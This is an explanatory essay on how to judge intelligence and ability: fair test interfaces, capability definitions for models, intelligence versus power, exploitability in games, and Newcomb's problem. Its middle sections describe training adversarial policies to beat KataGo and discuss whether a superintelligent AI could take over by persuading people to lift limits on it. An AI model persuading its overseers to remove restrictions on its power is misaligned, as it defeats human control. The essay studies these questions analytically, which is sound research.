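The physicist Stephen Hawking lost the ability to speak, and communicated through equipment that generated speech and assistants who followed his facial cues. Conventional intelligence tests would have severely disadvantaged him. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2013) argues that his slow and limited output was no reason to deny his intelligence. It compares him with people who have locked-in syndrome, which leaves a person conscious but almost completely paralysed. Those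 around Kate Allatt assumed that she was in a vegetative state until they realised that she could spell out words by blinking. Scott Routley was also thought to be vegetative, but researchers found from his brain scans that he could answer yes-or-no questions by imagining things.

These cases are good evidence that an agent can keep its intelligence when something blocks its output. But observers could tell because the patients had another way to communicate, which Allatt used to spell words and Hawking used to produce physics. The cases don't show how anyone could recognise intelligence in a patient who had no way to communicate at all.

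According to Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, a fair test keeps the task the same and fits the interface to the individual. Examiners already do this when they give a written test to a deaf person and a spoken one to a blind person. The same principle applies to the answer format and the time limit. A patient who can blink out one letter every 15 seconds needs over an hour to give a 250-letter answer, but only 15 seconds to choose among options A to D. An examiner who wants to measure her reasoning can use multiple-choice questions or give her enough time to spell out her answers.

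The interface must neither add information about the task nor hide any. If the clue beside the safe is in print, a Braille copy is fair to a blind agent, provided it contains everything in the original and no hints. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo mention a mathematical version of this rule, in which the two forms of the task match one to one. They add that the conversion may take computation, so the rule needs further limits. For example, a cipher can give each clue exactly one enciphered form without losing information, but the agent then has to break the cipher before it can start the task.

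An examiner who doesn't know which interface suits an agent can try several and keep the best score. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo similarly describe more universal tests as taking the maximum over less universal ones. But a careless examiner could mistake luck for ability. If she tested B once through each of 1,000 interfaces, B would have a 63% chance of opening the safe at least once. To avoid this mistake, she would have to test B again through the successful interface, where its chance would still be 0.1%.

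Adapting the interface also doesn't guarantee that the task measures the right thing. Researchers gave people and some standard learning programs the same exercises from a prototype intelligence test through different interfaces, and the people didn't clearly do better. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo concluded that the prototype didn't measure intelligence properly. Among other faults, they said, its patterns were too simple and it didn't adjust its difficulty to the test-taker. Their diagnosis is plausible, but it relies on a prior belief about who should have done better.

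The opposite mistake is to credit an agent with an ability because a test happens to suit it. *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) describes a student's program from 2003 that scored above the human average of 100 on some IQ tests. With about 960 lines of code and a list of 25,143 words, it could continue number series and find missing prefixes or suffixes. For most other kinds of question, it received the score expected from guessing. Nobody involved thought the program was intelligent. IQ tests take for granted many abilities that nearly all people share, so a good score means less when the test-taker may not have them.

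### Who chooses the conditions

An examiner who adapts a test chooses the conditions under which success counts. Suppose she gives every agent more time to help slow ones, and B uses it to enter more codes. With 10,000 tries and no repeats, B opens every working safe, but so does a device that counts up from 0000. Extra time for the patient who blinks is a fair adaptation only if the number of tries stays at ten.

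If success under *some* conditions were enough for ability, almost anything would be able to do almost anything. Harding and Sharadin examine this problem for language models in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* They suggest that many people in the field treat a model as capable of a task if it reliably succeeds under some background conditions.

That view has the advantage of separating competence from performance. The recurring example is Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He doesn't lose this competence when the lighting is poor or something distracts him. Similarly, a language model often gives better answers when a user rewords the request, although nothing inside the model has changed.

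But reliable success isn't enough either. Kevin might remember the label of every vase in the test, or the forgeries might happen to be more battered and Kevin might be sorting by wear. Harding and Sharadin describe a similar case in which a user tells a model to reply "57" to any question, then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The reply is correct, but the model hasn't added the numbers. They also cite work by McCoy and colleagues on BERT, an early language model that scored highly at judging whether one statement follows from others. BERT relied largely on simple rules, such as accepting a conclusion that shared enough words with the premises, and its performance dropped on examples where those rules gave the wrong answer.

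Harding and Sharadin therefore propose, roughly, that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks because they don't assume that a model is an agent. The model that replies "57" isn't trying to add, so its success doesn't count. Their proposal resembles the old definition that Austin criticised, but it requires only reliable success, so his example of a single missed putt doesn't refute it.

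Under the proposal, somebody must still choose the conditions. A tries to open the jammed safe and would fail every time, so somebody must decide to ask whether it would succeed if the bolts were sound. B tries to open safes and reliably succeeds when it has 10,000 tries, so it would be odd to deny that it can open them. But B can't use a clue to open a safe in ten tries. Naming the ability this precisely settles most of the conditions, since it fixes the number of tries and requires the clue to make a difference. An examiner can then swap the clue for another and see whether the agent tries different codes.

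Some of the remaining conditions on ability depend on what people want to know. Suppose Jane rides well but a thief has taken her bike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that whether she is able to ride depends on whether the speaker is asking about Jane or about her plans for this afternoon. The speaker's interests only determine which fact the question is about, and Jane has her sense of balance and no bike whoever is asking. This answers critics who find it implausible that a person's abilities should depend on somebody else's interests.

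Harding and Sharadin say that a test should resemble the setting in which people will use the model. A bank whose safes nearly always work should test safe-openers on working safes. If its guards regularly jam the bolts, the bank should also test whether an agent can notice and report the damage.

They are equally practical about separating a model from its conditions, and suggest treating a feature as part of the model if it stays the same in every evaluation. This works well for software, because developers can divide a program in several ways and need only agree on one. But it gives an odd result for a person, because if examiners always tested Hawking with his speech equipment, the equipment would count as part of him.

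### Intelligence that nobody can observe

A defender of outcome-based definitions may ask what it means for A to keep an ability it never gets to use. Legg and Hutter thought the intelligence of an agent with no wish to act had no practical importance, and they might say the same of an agent that only ever faces jammed safes.

Unlike the agent in Dowe and Hernández-Orallo's remark, a locked-in patient may badly want to affect her surroundings. Her intelligence can also be observed, even if nobody has observed it yet. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo say that first contact can take months or years, and during that time other people's belief that she is not conscious has serious consequences for her. An examiner who took her silence as proof that she lacked intelligence would have no reason to check whether she could communicate by blinking.

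Universal intelligence could give such a patient a high score or a very low one, depending on where the judge draws the boundary of the agent. If the agent is her brain, her paralysed body is part of the environment. The formula then averages over many other environments where signals from the brain have effects, and she can score well. If the agent is the whole patient, and her body can't act in any environment, she scores the same as an agent that does nothing. Legg and Hutter's definitions allow either choice, and the first fits the view that she has kept her intelligence.

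If an agent will never have a channel, results can't show whether it is intelligent. Routley's brain scans suggest that evidence can come from inside an agent when its behaviour provides none, but his scans were useful because he could change them to answer questions, which made them a channel. A patient who couldn't do even that might still be intelligent, and an observer would have to rely on what is known about brains like hers.

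### Whether intelligence brings power

Intelligence doesn't get people everything they want, even when their bodies work. In Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a humorous talk, Maciej Cegłowski imagines Hawking trying to get his cat into a carrier. Hawking can model the cat's behaviour and think of ways to persuade it, but he can't make it go in if it doesn't want to, despite what Cegłowski calls his "overpowering advantage in intelligence". Cegłowski is arguing against the claim, which he attributes to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that a machine far more intelligent than people could take over the world. He says such a machine would at first have no body and would have to persuade people to help it, as Hawking has to persuade the cat.

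Cegłowski then gives a stronger version of the example, in which Einstein tries to get an unwilling cat into a carrier. Einstein was physically strong, but he would have to use force, which has nothing to do with intelligence, and the cat might do quite well. Groups can fail too, as when Australian soldiers with machine guns set out to kill large numbers of emus in the 1930s and the birds scattered and got away.

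The cat example works only if intelligence is different from success in a particular case. Otherwise, the cat would be more intelligent than Hawking whenever it stayed out of the carrier. Cegłowski therefore relies on the distinction between ability and opportunity, and he is right that great intelligence doesn't guarantee a particular result.

Intelligence can still bring power in general, because an intelligent agent can often get round an obstacle by finding a tool, a helper or another route, as Romeo does at the wall. Hawking could have asked an assistant to pick up the cat, and people routinely move cats in carriers, a tool no cat has ever built. Because finding opportunities takes intelligence, a blocked agent may lack more than an opportunity. If A could have noticed a scratch on the bolt and asked for a locksmith, its failure to do so counts slightly against its intelligence.

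Cegłowski also describes a roommate, the smartest person he ever met, who lay around playing *World of Warcraft*. The roommate had opportunities and presumably the ability to use them, but he didn't want to. Jaster's account measures ability only by the situations in which an agent intends to succeed, so the roommate's lack of achievement is no evidence that he lacked ability.

The AI researcher François Chollet made a more systematic case in a 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing and a culture, and that a person's surroundings put a hard limit on what a better brain can achieve. He noted that many people with extremely high IQs lead ordinary lives. Eliezer Yudkowsky published a reply the same year, defending the possibility of an intelligence explosion.

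Comparisons between people favour Chollet, because two people with different IQs share a language, schools and tools, so their surroundings can easily matter more than the difference between their brains. Comparisons between species favour Yudkowsky, because a chimpanzee that grows up in a human household doesn't learn to do what the children there do. Human brains also largely created human surroundings, over many generations. Surroundings can therefore strictly limit what one person does in a lifetime but limit a species much less.

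In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They consider power the more useful concept for thinking about the risks of AI. Modern people have nearly the same biology as ancient people, but their knowledge and technology let them alter the planet's climate, which ancient people couldn't do. On this view, people can limit an AI system's power without limiting its intelligence.

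In the example of the guard and the safe, the jammed bolt is this kind of limit because it restricts what A can bring about without affecting its reasoning. But the limit may not last if A can reason about it too, since A might persuade the guard to repair the bolt. How much this matters depends on whether A can reach the guard and how easily the guard gives in. Neither the distinction between ability and opportunity nor this objection establishes how much power a given amount of intelligence brings, which probably varies by setting.

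Chen examines six kinds of definition of intelligence and finds the ones based on accurate prediction the most promising, but he objects that they don't explain how a prediction leads to action or benefit. His own definition, the Extended Predictive Hypothesis, includes both the ability to predict accurately and the ability to benefit from predictions. A forecaster who correctly expects rain but leaves her umbrella at home has only the ability to predict.

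This definition's fairness to blocked agents depends on whether it means general or specific ability. A prisoner who predicts every storm correctly gets no benefit from his predictions in his cell. If Chen's second ability is general, the prisoner has it, because he would take shelter if he could. If it is specific, locking the cell door makes him less intelligent. The general reading is clearly better, and it suits Chen's purpose of comparing agents. But it means a judge must again choose conditions, to decide which benefits the prisoner would have gained outside.

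Chen's method also suggests why the dispute over power is so hard to settle. He follows the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who found that people arguing about "probability" were using one word for two concepts, the degree to which evidence confirms a claim and how often something happens in the long run. Carnap thought no broader concept covered both. "Intelligence" may have a similar problem. Two people can agree on everything that happened in the room and still disagree about Hawking's intelligence. One, who means skill in prediction and choice, will say he is no less intelligent when the cat stays out of the carrier, while the other, who means the power to get results, will say he is less intelligent than his assistant.

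## Opponents who work against the agent

Unlike a jammed bolt, the cat avoiding the carrier reacts to what Hawking tries. When an opponent tries to make an agent fail, the agent's results depend partly on how good the opponent is. The agent's regret is also harder to define, because the best policy depends on how the opponent will reply.

The clearest cases are zero-sum games, in which one player gains exactly what the other loses. Two perfect players can't both win such a game, so a loss alone doesn't show poor play. In one small game, two players take turns removing one or two matches from a pile of three, and whoever takes the last match wins. Whether the first player takes one match or two, the second can take the rest, so the first player always loses to a competent opponent without making a mistake.

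### The value of a game

In matching pennies, Ruth and Ivan each hide a coin showing heads or tails, then reveal them together. Ruth wins 1 from Ivan if the coins match, and he wins 1 from her if they don't. If Ruth shows heads with probability p, she earns 2p − 1 a round on average when Ivan shows heads and 1 − 2p when he shows tails. Each number is the negative of the other, so unless both are 0, Ivan can pick the side that costs her money.

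If Ruth shows heads 70% of the time, Ivan can always show tails. She then wins 30% of the rounds and loses 70%, an average loss of 0.4 a round. If she secretly tosses her coin each time, she averages 0 whatever he does. A minimax player judges every policy by the worst result an opponent could force on it and picks the policy whose worst result is best, which for Ruth is the 50-50 coin toss.

The expected payoff she can guarantee in this way is the value of the game, which is 0 here. The mathematician John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of options has a value, provided the players may randomise. If both play minimax policies, neither can gain by changing alone. Game theorists call such a pair an equilibrium.

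*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) defines a policy's exploitability as what the best possible opponent would earn against it, minus the value of the game. Exploitability is 0 for tossing the coin, 0.4 for showing heads 70% of the time, and 1 for always showing heads.

Exploitability may not show up in the results. If Ivan also tosses his coin, Ruth averages 0 with any policy, including one that favors heads. A perfect player is therefore a poor test of her skill in this game, because he never punishes her mistakes. To expose her habit, Ivan would have to show tails more often, which would make him exploitable too.

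If Ivan sees Ruth's coin before he chooses, every policy loses her 1 a round, so the value of the game for her is −1 and her result doesn't measure how well she plays. But if he peeks in only half the rounds, at random, her skill matters again. Tossing the coin then loses 0.5 a round on average, while showing heads 70% of the time loses 0.7 if he shows tails whenever he hasn't peeked.

The guard at the safe can play a similar game. Suppose there are two identical safes, he can jam only one, and an agent has time to try only one. If each agent chooses by tossing a coin, it finds a working bolt half the time, so agent A averages 0.5 and agent B 0.0005. But if A always tries the left-hand safe and the guard knows it, A averages 0 and falls behind B, even though it still reads the clue perfectly.

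### Playing safe and exploiting weakness

Minimax play protects a player against the best opponent, but most opponents are weaker than that. In rock-paper-scissors, the minimax policy is to choose each move with probability 1/3. Against someone who always plays rock, this policy wins, loses and draws equally often, so it scores 0 on average. An observant player soon switches to paper and scores 1 a round. She needs little evidence, since a random player would open with five rocks in a row only once in 243 games.

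The observant player takes a risk, however. If her opponent was only pretending to be simple, he can switch to scissors and win every round until she notices. She could compromise by playing paper half the time and each of the other moves a quarter of the time. This averages a gain of 0.25 a round against constant rock and a loss of 0.25 against constant scissors. As long as she plays rock and scissors equally often, any increase in her gain against a weak opponent raises her possible loss to a cunning one by the same amount.

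Playing safely and exploiting weakness are therefore different skills, and a judge who measures only exploitability will miss how well a player exploits others. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence would score the observant player higher than the minimax player, because a program that always plays rock is very short and so gets a lot of weight. The minimax player averages 0 against that program, as it does against every other. Against a world champion, the minimax player may still be the better choice.

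### Tests that contain other agents

Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo (2018) point out in *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* that using opponents to measure intelligence is circular. A game's difficulty depends on the opponent's intelligence, so the judge has to know how intelligent the opponent is before using the game to measure the agent. They studied the problem with the prototype test on which people had not clearly outscored simple learning programs. One possible reason for that odd result was that the test hardly involved other agents.

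Each environment has nine cells with one-way links between them. Two characters, Good and Evil, move between the cells. Good leaves positive rewards behind and Evil leaves negative ones. A reward loses half its value at every step until an agent enters the cell and collects it. Agents in the same cell share the reward.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues tested six agents in 100 environments. An "oracle" had access to Good's next move, a "follower" moved to Good whenever Good was in a neighbouring cell, and a third agent moved at random. The other three were standard learning programs, Q-learning and the related SARSA and QV-learning. When each agent was alone with Good and Evil, the follower averaged slightly more than 0.5 and the random agent averaged 0. The learning programs came close to the follower after 10,000 steps.

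When all six agents competed in the same environments, the learning programs did no better than the random agent. They still scored less than 0.02 after 10,000 steps when Insa-Cabrera and colleagues removed the oracle and the follower, so the low scores were not simply due to those two taking all the good rewards.

They blame the number of situations the programs had to learn about. These programs keep a separate record for each arrangement of the cells' contents. With five other agents and nine cells, the other agents alone can stand in 9⁵ = 59,049 arrangements, far more than a program can encounter in 10,000 steps. The random agent made the environment much harder to learn, even though it wasn't trying to obstruct anyone.

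Next the researchers removed the random agent too and ran the test for 100,000 steps. The scores of Q-learning and SARSA rose to nearly 0.2, and QV-learning's rose to about 0.1. This fits the explanation, but they changed two things at once, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the longer test. The scores also can't be compared directly with those of agents tested alone, because three agents were now dividing the same rewards.

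Cooperation didn't reliably help. When the learning programs and the random agent pooled their rewards, the programs did worse than when they competed, apparently because a program couldn't separate the effect of its own moves on the reward from the effect of the others' moves. In another test, two copies of Q-learning played as a team against two copies of SARSA. The teams did about equally well, but within a team one copy typically averaged about 0.13 and the other almost 0. Identical programs evidently can get very different scores in the same environment, although Insa-Cabrera and colleagues sorted each pair into better and worse after the fact, which produces a gap even when only luck separates the two.

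When an agent's score falls after other agents arrive, a judge can't conclude that the others outplayed it, because they may just have been in the way. The other agents took most of the positive rewards, which pushed the random agent's score slightly below 0, so the environments were no longer balanced in Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's sense.

One proposed way out of the circle, the Darwin-Wallace distribution, builds a population of opponents over generations. It starts with mostly very simple programs, puts them together in random environments, and tends to replace those that earn little reward. Each new generation has to succeed among the agents of the previous one. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues admit that this would be difficult to carry out, but their results suggest that even the first generation would make a test much harder.

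### Ratings and handicaps

Chess and Go organisations deal with the circularity by estimating all the players' strengths together from their results against one another. The best-known method is named after Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-American physicist. It gives each player a number and predicts the player's average score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − player's rating) / 400))

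Equally rated players each have an expected score of 0.5. A player rated 200 points above the opponent has an expected score of about 0.76, and one rated 400 points above has about 0.91. After each game, a player's rating changes in proportion to the difference between the actual and expected scores. If the largest possible change is 20 points, losing to someone rated 400 points higher lowers a player's rating by only 1.8 points, while beating them raises it by 18.2. The small penalty for losing to a much stronger opponent is similar to Witmer's view that failure shouldn't count against someone when success is unlikely.

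This adjustment assumes that a single number can describe a player's strength. If Ruth leads Ivan by 200 points and Ivan leads a third player by 200, Ruth must lead that player by 400 and beat him about ten times as often as she loses. The assumption fails in rock-paper-scissors. If one player always plays rock, one always paper and one always scissors, each wins and loses equally often, so all three get the same rating. The formula then predicts an even contest between any two of them, although the same player always wins. If more rock players join, the paper player's rating rises even though she plays the same way as before.

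The people who run KataGo, a Go program that improves mainly by playing against itself, warn on its training site that its ratings may be slightly inflated because its versions play only one another. This is so even though they rate the versions from about 2.1 million games and choose a variety of opponents to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects. The ratings also favour slower versions, because every version examines the same number of positions rather than having the same amount of time. Doubling a version's speed may be worth 150 to 250 rating points.

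Another way to adjust for strength is to change the game, for example by giving the weaker player a handicap. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked Go player, Shin Jin-seo, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points. He chose it because "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game", according to Son in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*. The handicap made the result more informative, because three losses in even games would have shown little about how far behind he was.

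Shin lost the first game but won the second by 4.5 points, partly by splitting a large group of KataGo's stones (Korea JoongAng Daily, *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*). He won the third by 11.5 points, after starting with an estimated 99% chance of winning, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). That estimate reflects the position more than Shin's ability, since he had lost the first game with the same handicap. He said he couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones. Someone with only a 30% chance in each game would still win at least two of three games about 22% of the time.

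Shin also noticed that KataGo "doesn't take desperate risks" when it is behind. A person giving a handicap would probably set traps for a human opponent. KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself, and a trap has little value against a player strong enough to see it. Its caution did it little harm in those games, but may have made Shin's lead easier to protect.

### A champion that loses to a beginner

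A few years earlier, KataGo had lost most of its games to an opponent that amateurs could beat. Wang and colleagues had trained this opponent, which they called an adversary, against a frozen copy of KataGo to find its weaknesses. The adversary learned only from its own moves. While planning, it could use KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's likely replies. It began by playing at random and faced earlier, weaker versions of KataGo before stronger ones.

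The first adversary was trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, that is, without looking ahead. It won by getting KataGo to end the game too early. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that prevented this mistake, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

A second adversary, trained against the repaired program with about 14% as much computation as KataGo's training, steers the game towards a kind of position that KataGo badly misjudges. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against an unrepaired KataGo searching 4,096 positions a move, which is enough to play much better than any human. When KataGo searched ten million positions a move, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. In the games KataGo lost, it typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the decisive setback.

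No single list of ratings can fit the results among the adversary, KataGo and human players. By the rating formula, the adversary's score of 97.3% against KataGo would put it about 620 points above KataGo, but it loses to amateurs, who lose to professionals, who lose to KataGo.

If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and the players take each colour equally often, the value of the game is 0. An opponent who beats KataGo 97.3% of the time earns an average of about 0.95 a game. KataGo's exploitability is therefore at least 0.95 out of a maximum of 1, and it could be higher, since a better opponent might exist. By this measure, KataGo is almost as exploitable as someone who always shows heads in matching pennies, though the winning reply is far harder to find.

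KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions like those that had given it trouble. The new versions soon beat the old adversary, so Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, and it then won 47% of 400 games against one of the new versions.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others. In the second, a program and an adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. For the third, they built a Go program with a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer, in case the usual design had caused the weakness. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program.

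| Defence | Positions searched per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on troublesome positions (December 2023 version) | 512 | 91% |
| Training on troublesome positions (May 2024 version) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did help. The adversary that won 81% of its games against the program from the nine rounds won only 4% when that program searched 4,096 positions a move, and a different adversary achieved the 42%. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one fixed adversary takes little computation compared with training that adversary. But no defence stopped the next adversary, and most of the successful adversaries exploited variations on the same general weakness. People find these variations about equally easy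 to handle, whereas a program that had learned to deal with one often failed on the next.

Later work has made it easier to search for agents' weaknesses, but it hasn't shown that KataGo's is gone. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that doesn't need to train an opponent before looking for situations where a given agent plays badly. In August 2026, KataGo's own training run switched to transformer networks, which its developers call stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones. Tseng and colleagues' result gives some reason to doubt that a new design alone will fix the problem. But their transformer was a much weaker player, so its defeats don't establish how the new networks would do.

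### A gap in skill or a tailored opponent

The forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* draws the harsher conclusion, and there is a good case for it. KataGo could see the whole board, had plenty of time, and had better moves available, so nothing blocked it the way the jammed bolt blocks agent A. KataGo lost because it misjudged positions that an amateur can learn to judge correctly. Tseng and colleagues call a program "human robust" if nobody can lead it into game-losing blunders that a human wouldn't make, and none of their defended programs met that standard.

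Another question in the post is whether KataGo has a few faults that developers can repair or so many that someone can always train another adversary. The results of later experiments fall somewhere in between. New adversaries kept succeeding, but mostly in the same general way, which suggests one fault that the programs never properly unlearned.

The defence of KataGo starts with the fact that it could not learn during the attack. Wang and colleagues assumed that their victim followed a fixed policy, so their adversary could lose to it repeatedly during more than 2,000 days of processor time without KataGo learning anything. If a human champion forgot every game as soon as it ended, a patient team could practise against her for years until it found a habit to exploit, and then beat her the same way every day. Nobody has done this to a person, so nobody knows how exploitable human champions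 are. Wang and colleagues accept that KataGo must have weak spots because perfect play is out of reach in a game with about 10¹⁷² possible positions, a reason that surely applies to people too.

This is a good reason not to rank KataGo below the amateurs who beat its adversary, but a weaker reason to dismiss the fault, because the fault doesn't depend on a perfectly tailored opponent. One of Wang's colleagues, a strong Go player, learned the method by studying the adversary's games. Without help from a computer, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, and even won after giving it a nine-stone handicap. The adversary itself won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other very strong programs that it had never trained against. These rates are low, but still higher than we would expect from a player that loses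 to amateurs.

KataGo is therefore far better than any human at Go as people normally play it, but it lacks a piece of understanding that many amateurs have. A judge should report both the average result against ordinary opponents, which doesn't reflect this gap, and the worst-case result, which reflects little else.

A fairer comparison with people would let the program learn between games. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that do this, updating a program while its opponents are still looking for a weakness. Agent A also needs to be able to learn if it always goes to the left-hand safe, because otherwise the guard will beat it every day. If it can learn, a few jammed bolts in a row should be enough to make it try the right-hand safe, and the guard will have to guess which safe it will choose next.

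## Rewards that depend on what kind of agent is choosing

A guard who guesses which of the safes agent A will try next is competing with A. Others predict what agents will do without competing with them, and reward or punish them in advance. For example, a bank may refuse a woman a loan because it expects her to default. Philosophers have argued about such cases for more than fifty years, mostly by discussing a puzzle about two boxes.

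### Newcomb's problem

A woman faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take only the opaque box, or she can take both. The day before, a predictor who is right 99% of the time guessed what she would do. He put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he expected her to take only that box, and left it empty if he expected her to take both. Nothing she does now can change what is in the opaque box. She knows all this and wants as much money as possible.

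The philosopher Robert Nozick published this puzzle, known as Newcomb's problem, in 1969. People who take only the opaque box find $1,000,000 in it 99% of the time, so they average $990,000. People who take both boxes get $1,000 when the predictor is right and $1,001,000 when he is wrong, so they average 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

Taking one box therefore seems obviously right, but there is also an argument for taking both. Suppose the woman has a friend who can see into the opaque box from behind. Whether the box is full or empty, he hopes she will take both, since she would get $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if it is full and $1,000 instead of nothing if it is empty. So she knows without asking that he would advise her to take both.

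Each answer follows from a general theory of choice. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news about how things will turn out. That action is taking one box, because it suggests that the million is there. Causal decision theory recommends the action with the best expected effects. Taking one box leaves $1,000 behind and has no effect on what the opaque box contains, so this theory recommends taking both.

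### The argument from riches

People who take one box like to ask people who take both, "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Behind the taunt is an argument:

1. One-boxers end up much richer, on average, than two-boxers.
2. The woman knows this before she chooses.
3. If she knows that people who choose one way end up poorer, on average, than people who choose another way, and she wants only money, then it is irrational for her to choose the poorer way.
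4. It is therefore irrational for her to take both boxes.

Causal decision theorists accept the first two premises and reject the third. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, David Lewis (1981) replied that two-boxers never had a choice about the million, because when they chose, "there were no millions to be had". Allan Gibbard and William Harper had already argued in 1978 that if a good predictor richly rewards the irrational choices he expects, irrational people will get rich. James Joyce endorsed the same reply in 1999. On this view, comparing one-boxers' and two-boxers' winnings doesn't show who chose better, because only the one-boxers had a million available to them.

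Lewis admitted that one-boxers could consistently reject this reply. He considered whether a predictor could put one-boxers at a disadvantage instead, by promising the million to anyone who makes the choice that is irrational under evidential decision theory. He proved that no such promise can be convincing. Suppose taking one box is irrational under the theory. The predictor then fills the box for people who take only that box, so taking it is strong evidence of getting the million, which makes it rational under the theory. The same contradiction follows if taking both boxes is irrational. If the two choices are equally rational, nobody gets the million, and taking both boxes is better by $1,000, so the choices aren't equal.

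A predictor can therefore openly reward irrationality as causal decision theory defines it, but not as evidential decision theory defines it. One-boxers may see this as a strength of their theory. Lewis thought it showed only that the two sides had no common ground for settling the dispute, which he called a "standoff".

The two sides also disagree about which outcomes were available. *Newcomb University* notes that in a similar case, where the causal theorist keeps getting electric shocks, she can say that agents like her typically had only painful outcomes to choose from. Her opponents can reply by using a different notion of an available outcome. The same difficulty came up in the discussion of regret in the safe example.

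### Blue eyes and a fair coin

*Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (Wells 2019) supports the causal reply with a case where an observer who looks at people's eyes replaces the predictor. The observer puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he judges that a person has blue eyes, and otherwise leaves it empty. Suppose that blue-eyed people tend to take one box and everyone else tends to take both. The one-boxers end up far richer, but nobody would say that they chose well, because they got rich through their eye colour and each passed up an extra $1,000.

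Wells treats the argument from riches as an inference to the best explanation, so he attacks the premise that one-boxers are richer *because* they choose rationally. He says that if the predictor in Newcomb's problem uses a brain scan, the better explanation is that one-boxers tend to have a certain brain feature and the predictor rewards people who have it.

A one-boxer can answer that people know their eye colour before they choose. A green-eyed woman therefore learns nothing new about the box's contents by taking one box, and evidential decision theory correctly advises her to take both, as Wells acknowledges. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the agent's choice is evidence about the prediction. The eye-colour case shows that the richer group has not always chosen better, but evidential decision theory does not rely on the claim that it has.

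Some causal theorists have tried to show that evidential decision theorists can also end up predictably poorer. Frank Arntzenius proposed an example in 2008. Ahmed and Price (2012), in *Arntzenius on ‘Why ain’cha rich?’*, defended evidential decision theory and argued that the example was subtly incoherent. Wells also considers it unsound and offers his own example.

In Wells's example, somebody tosses a fair coin and puts either a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000 in a box. An agent must take the box, but can choose whether to pay $3,000 for it or take it for free. Paying looks absurd. A predictor has guessed what the agent will do and set a light based on his guess and what is in the box. The light is on if the box holds the cheque and he expects the agent to take it for free, and off if the box holds the bill and he expects the agent to pay. In the other two cases, he tosses a coin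 to set it.

Suppose the predictor is perfect and an evidential theorist sees that the light is on. If she pays, the predictor must have expected it, so the box can't hold the bill and she gains $3,000 for certain. If she takes the box for free, the chance of a cheque is two in three, and she gains $2,667 on average. She therefore pays. If the light is off, paying loses her $3,667 on average and taking the box for free loses her $4,000 for certain, so she pays in this case too.

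But before she looks at the light, she can work out that paying loses $2,000 on average and taking the box for free gains $1,000 on average. Wells lets her spend $2,000 to avoid seeing the light. She does so, takes the box for free, and loses $1,000 on average. A causal theorist looks at the light, takes the box for free anyway, and gains $1,000 on average. Both have the same opportunities, since a fair coin decides what is in the box.

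The evidential theorist would do equally well if she could bind herself at the start to look at the light and still take the box for free. Wells replies that the causal theorist can't bind herself either but still makes money. Ahmed's response, *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb’s Problem and Elsewhere*, denies that Wells has described a decision problem in which his claim is true. It derives four possible problems from the example and argues that evidential theorists do at least as well as causal theorists in all of them.

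Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, attacks the claim that two-boxers had no opportunity to get the million. In a Frankfurt case, a man does something for his own reasons while a bystander stands ready to make him do it if he seems likely to choose otherwise. Philosophers who use these cases typically say the bystander leaves the man no alternative. Ahmed argues that nobody who accepts this can also excuse two-boxers by saying they had no opportunity, though the excuse remains open to anyone who thinks the man did have an alternative.

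Some people who favour taking both boxes reject the usual reason for it. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, argue that there are counterexamples to the standard principle, on which people should take whichever option is better no matter how the boxes were filled. They defend two-boxing with a different principle, which links rational choice to guidance and to getting the most actual value.

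### Comparing agents in the same long run

If unequal opportunities spoil the comparison, a judge could try to make them equal. *Riches and Rationality* (Gallow 2019) explores this idea in a dialogue between Erica, who takes one box, and Chloe, who takes both. Chloe reminds Erica of Fred, who played a similar game with two transparent cups. Fred saw $100 in one and $10 in the other, and took only the $100. Erica's first cup was empty, so Fred ended up richer than she did.

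Erica agrees that Fred should have taken the $10 too. But she says it is unfair to compare her with Fred, because they faced different choices with the cups. In her view, two people face the same choice only if they have the same options, beliefs and desires, as she and Chloe did with the opaque box. So both sides accept that the richer agent may not have chosen better, but they disagree about what a judge has to hold fixed when comparing agents.

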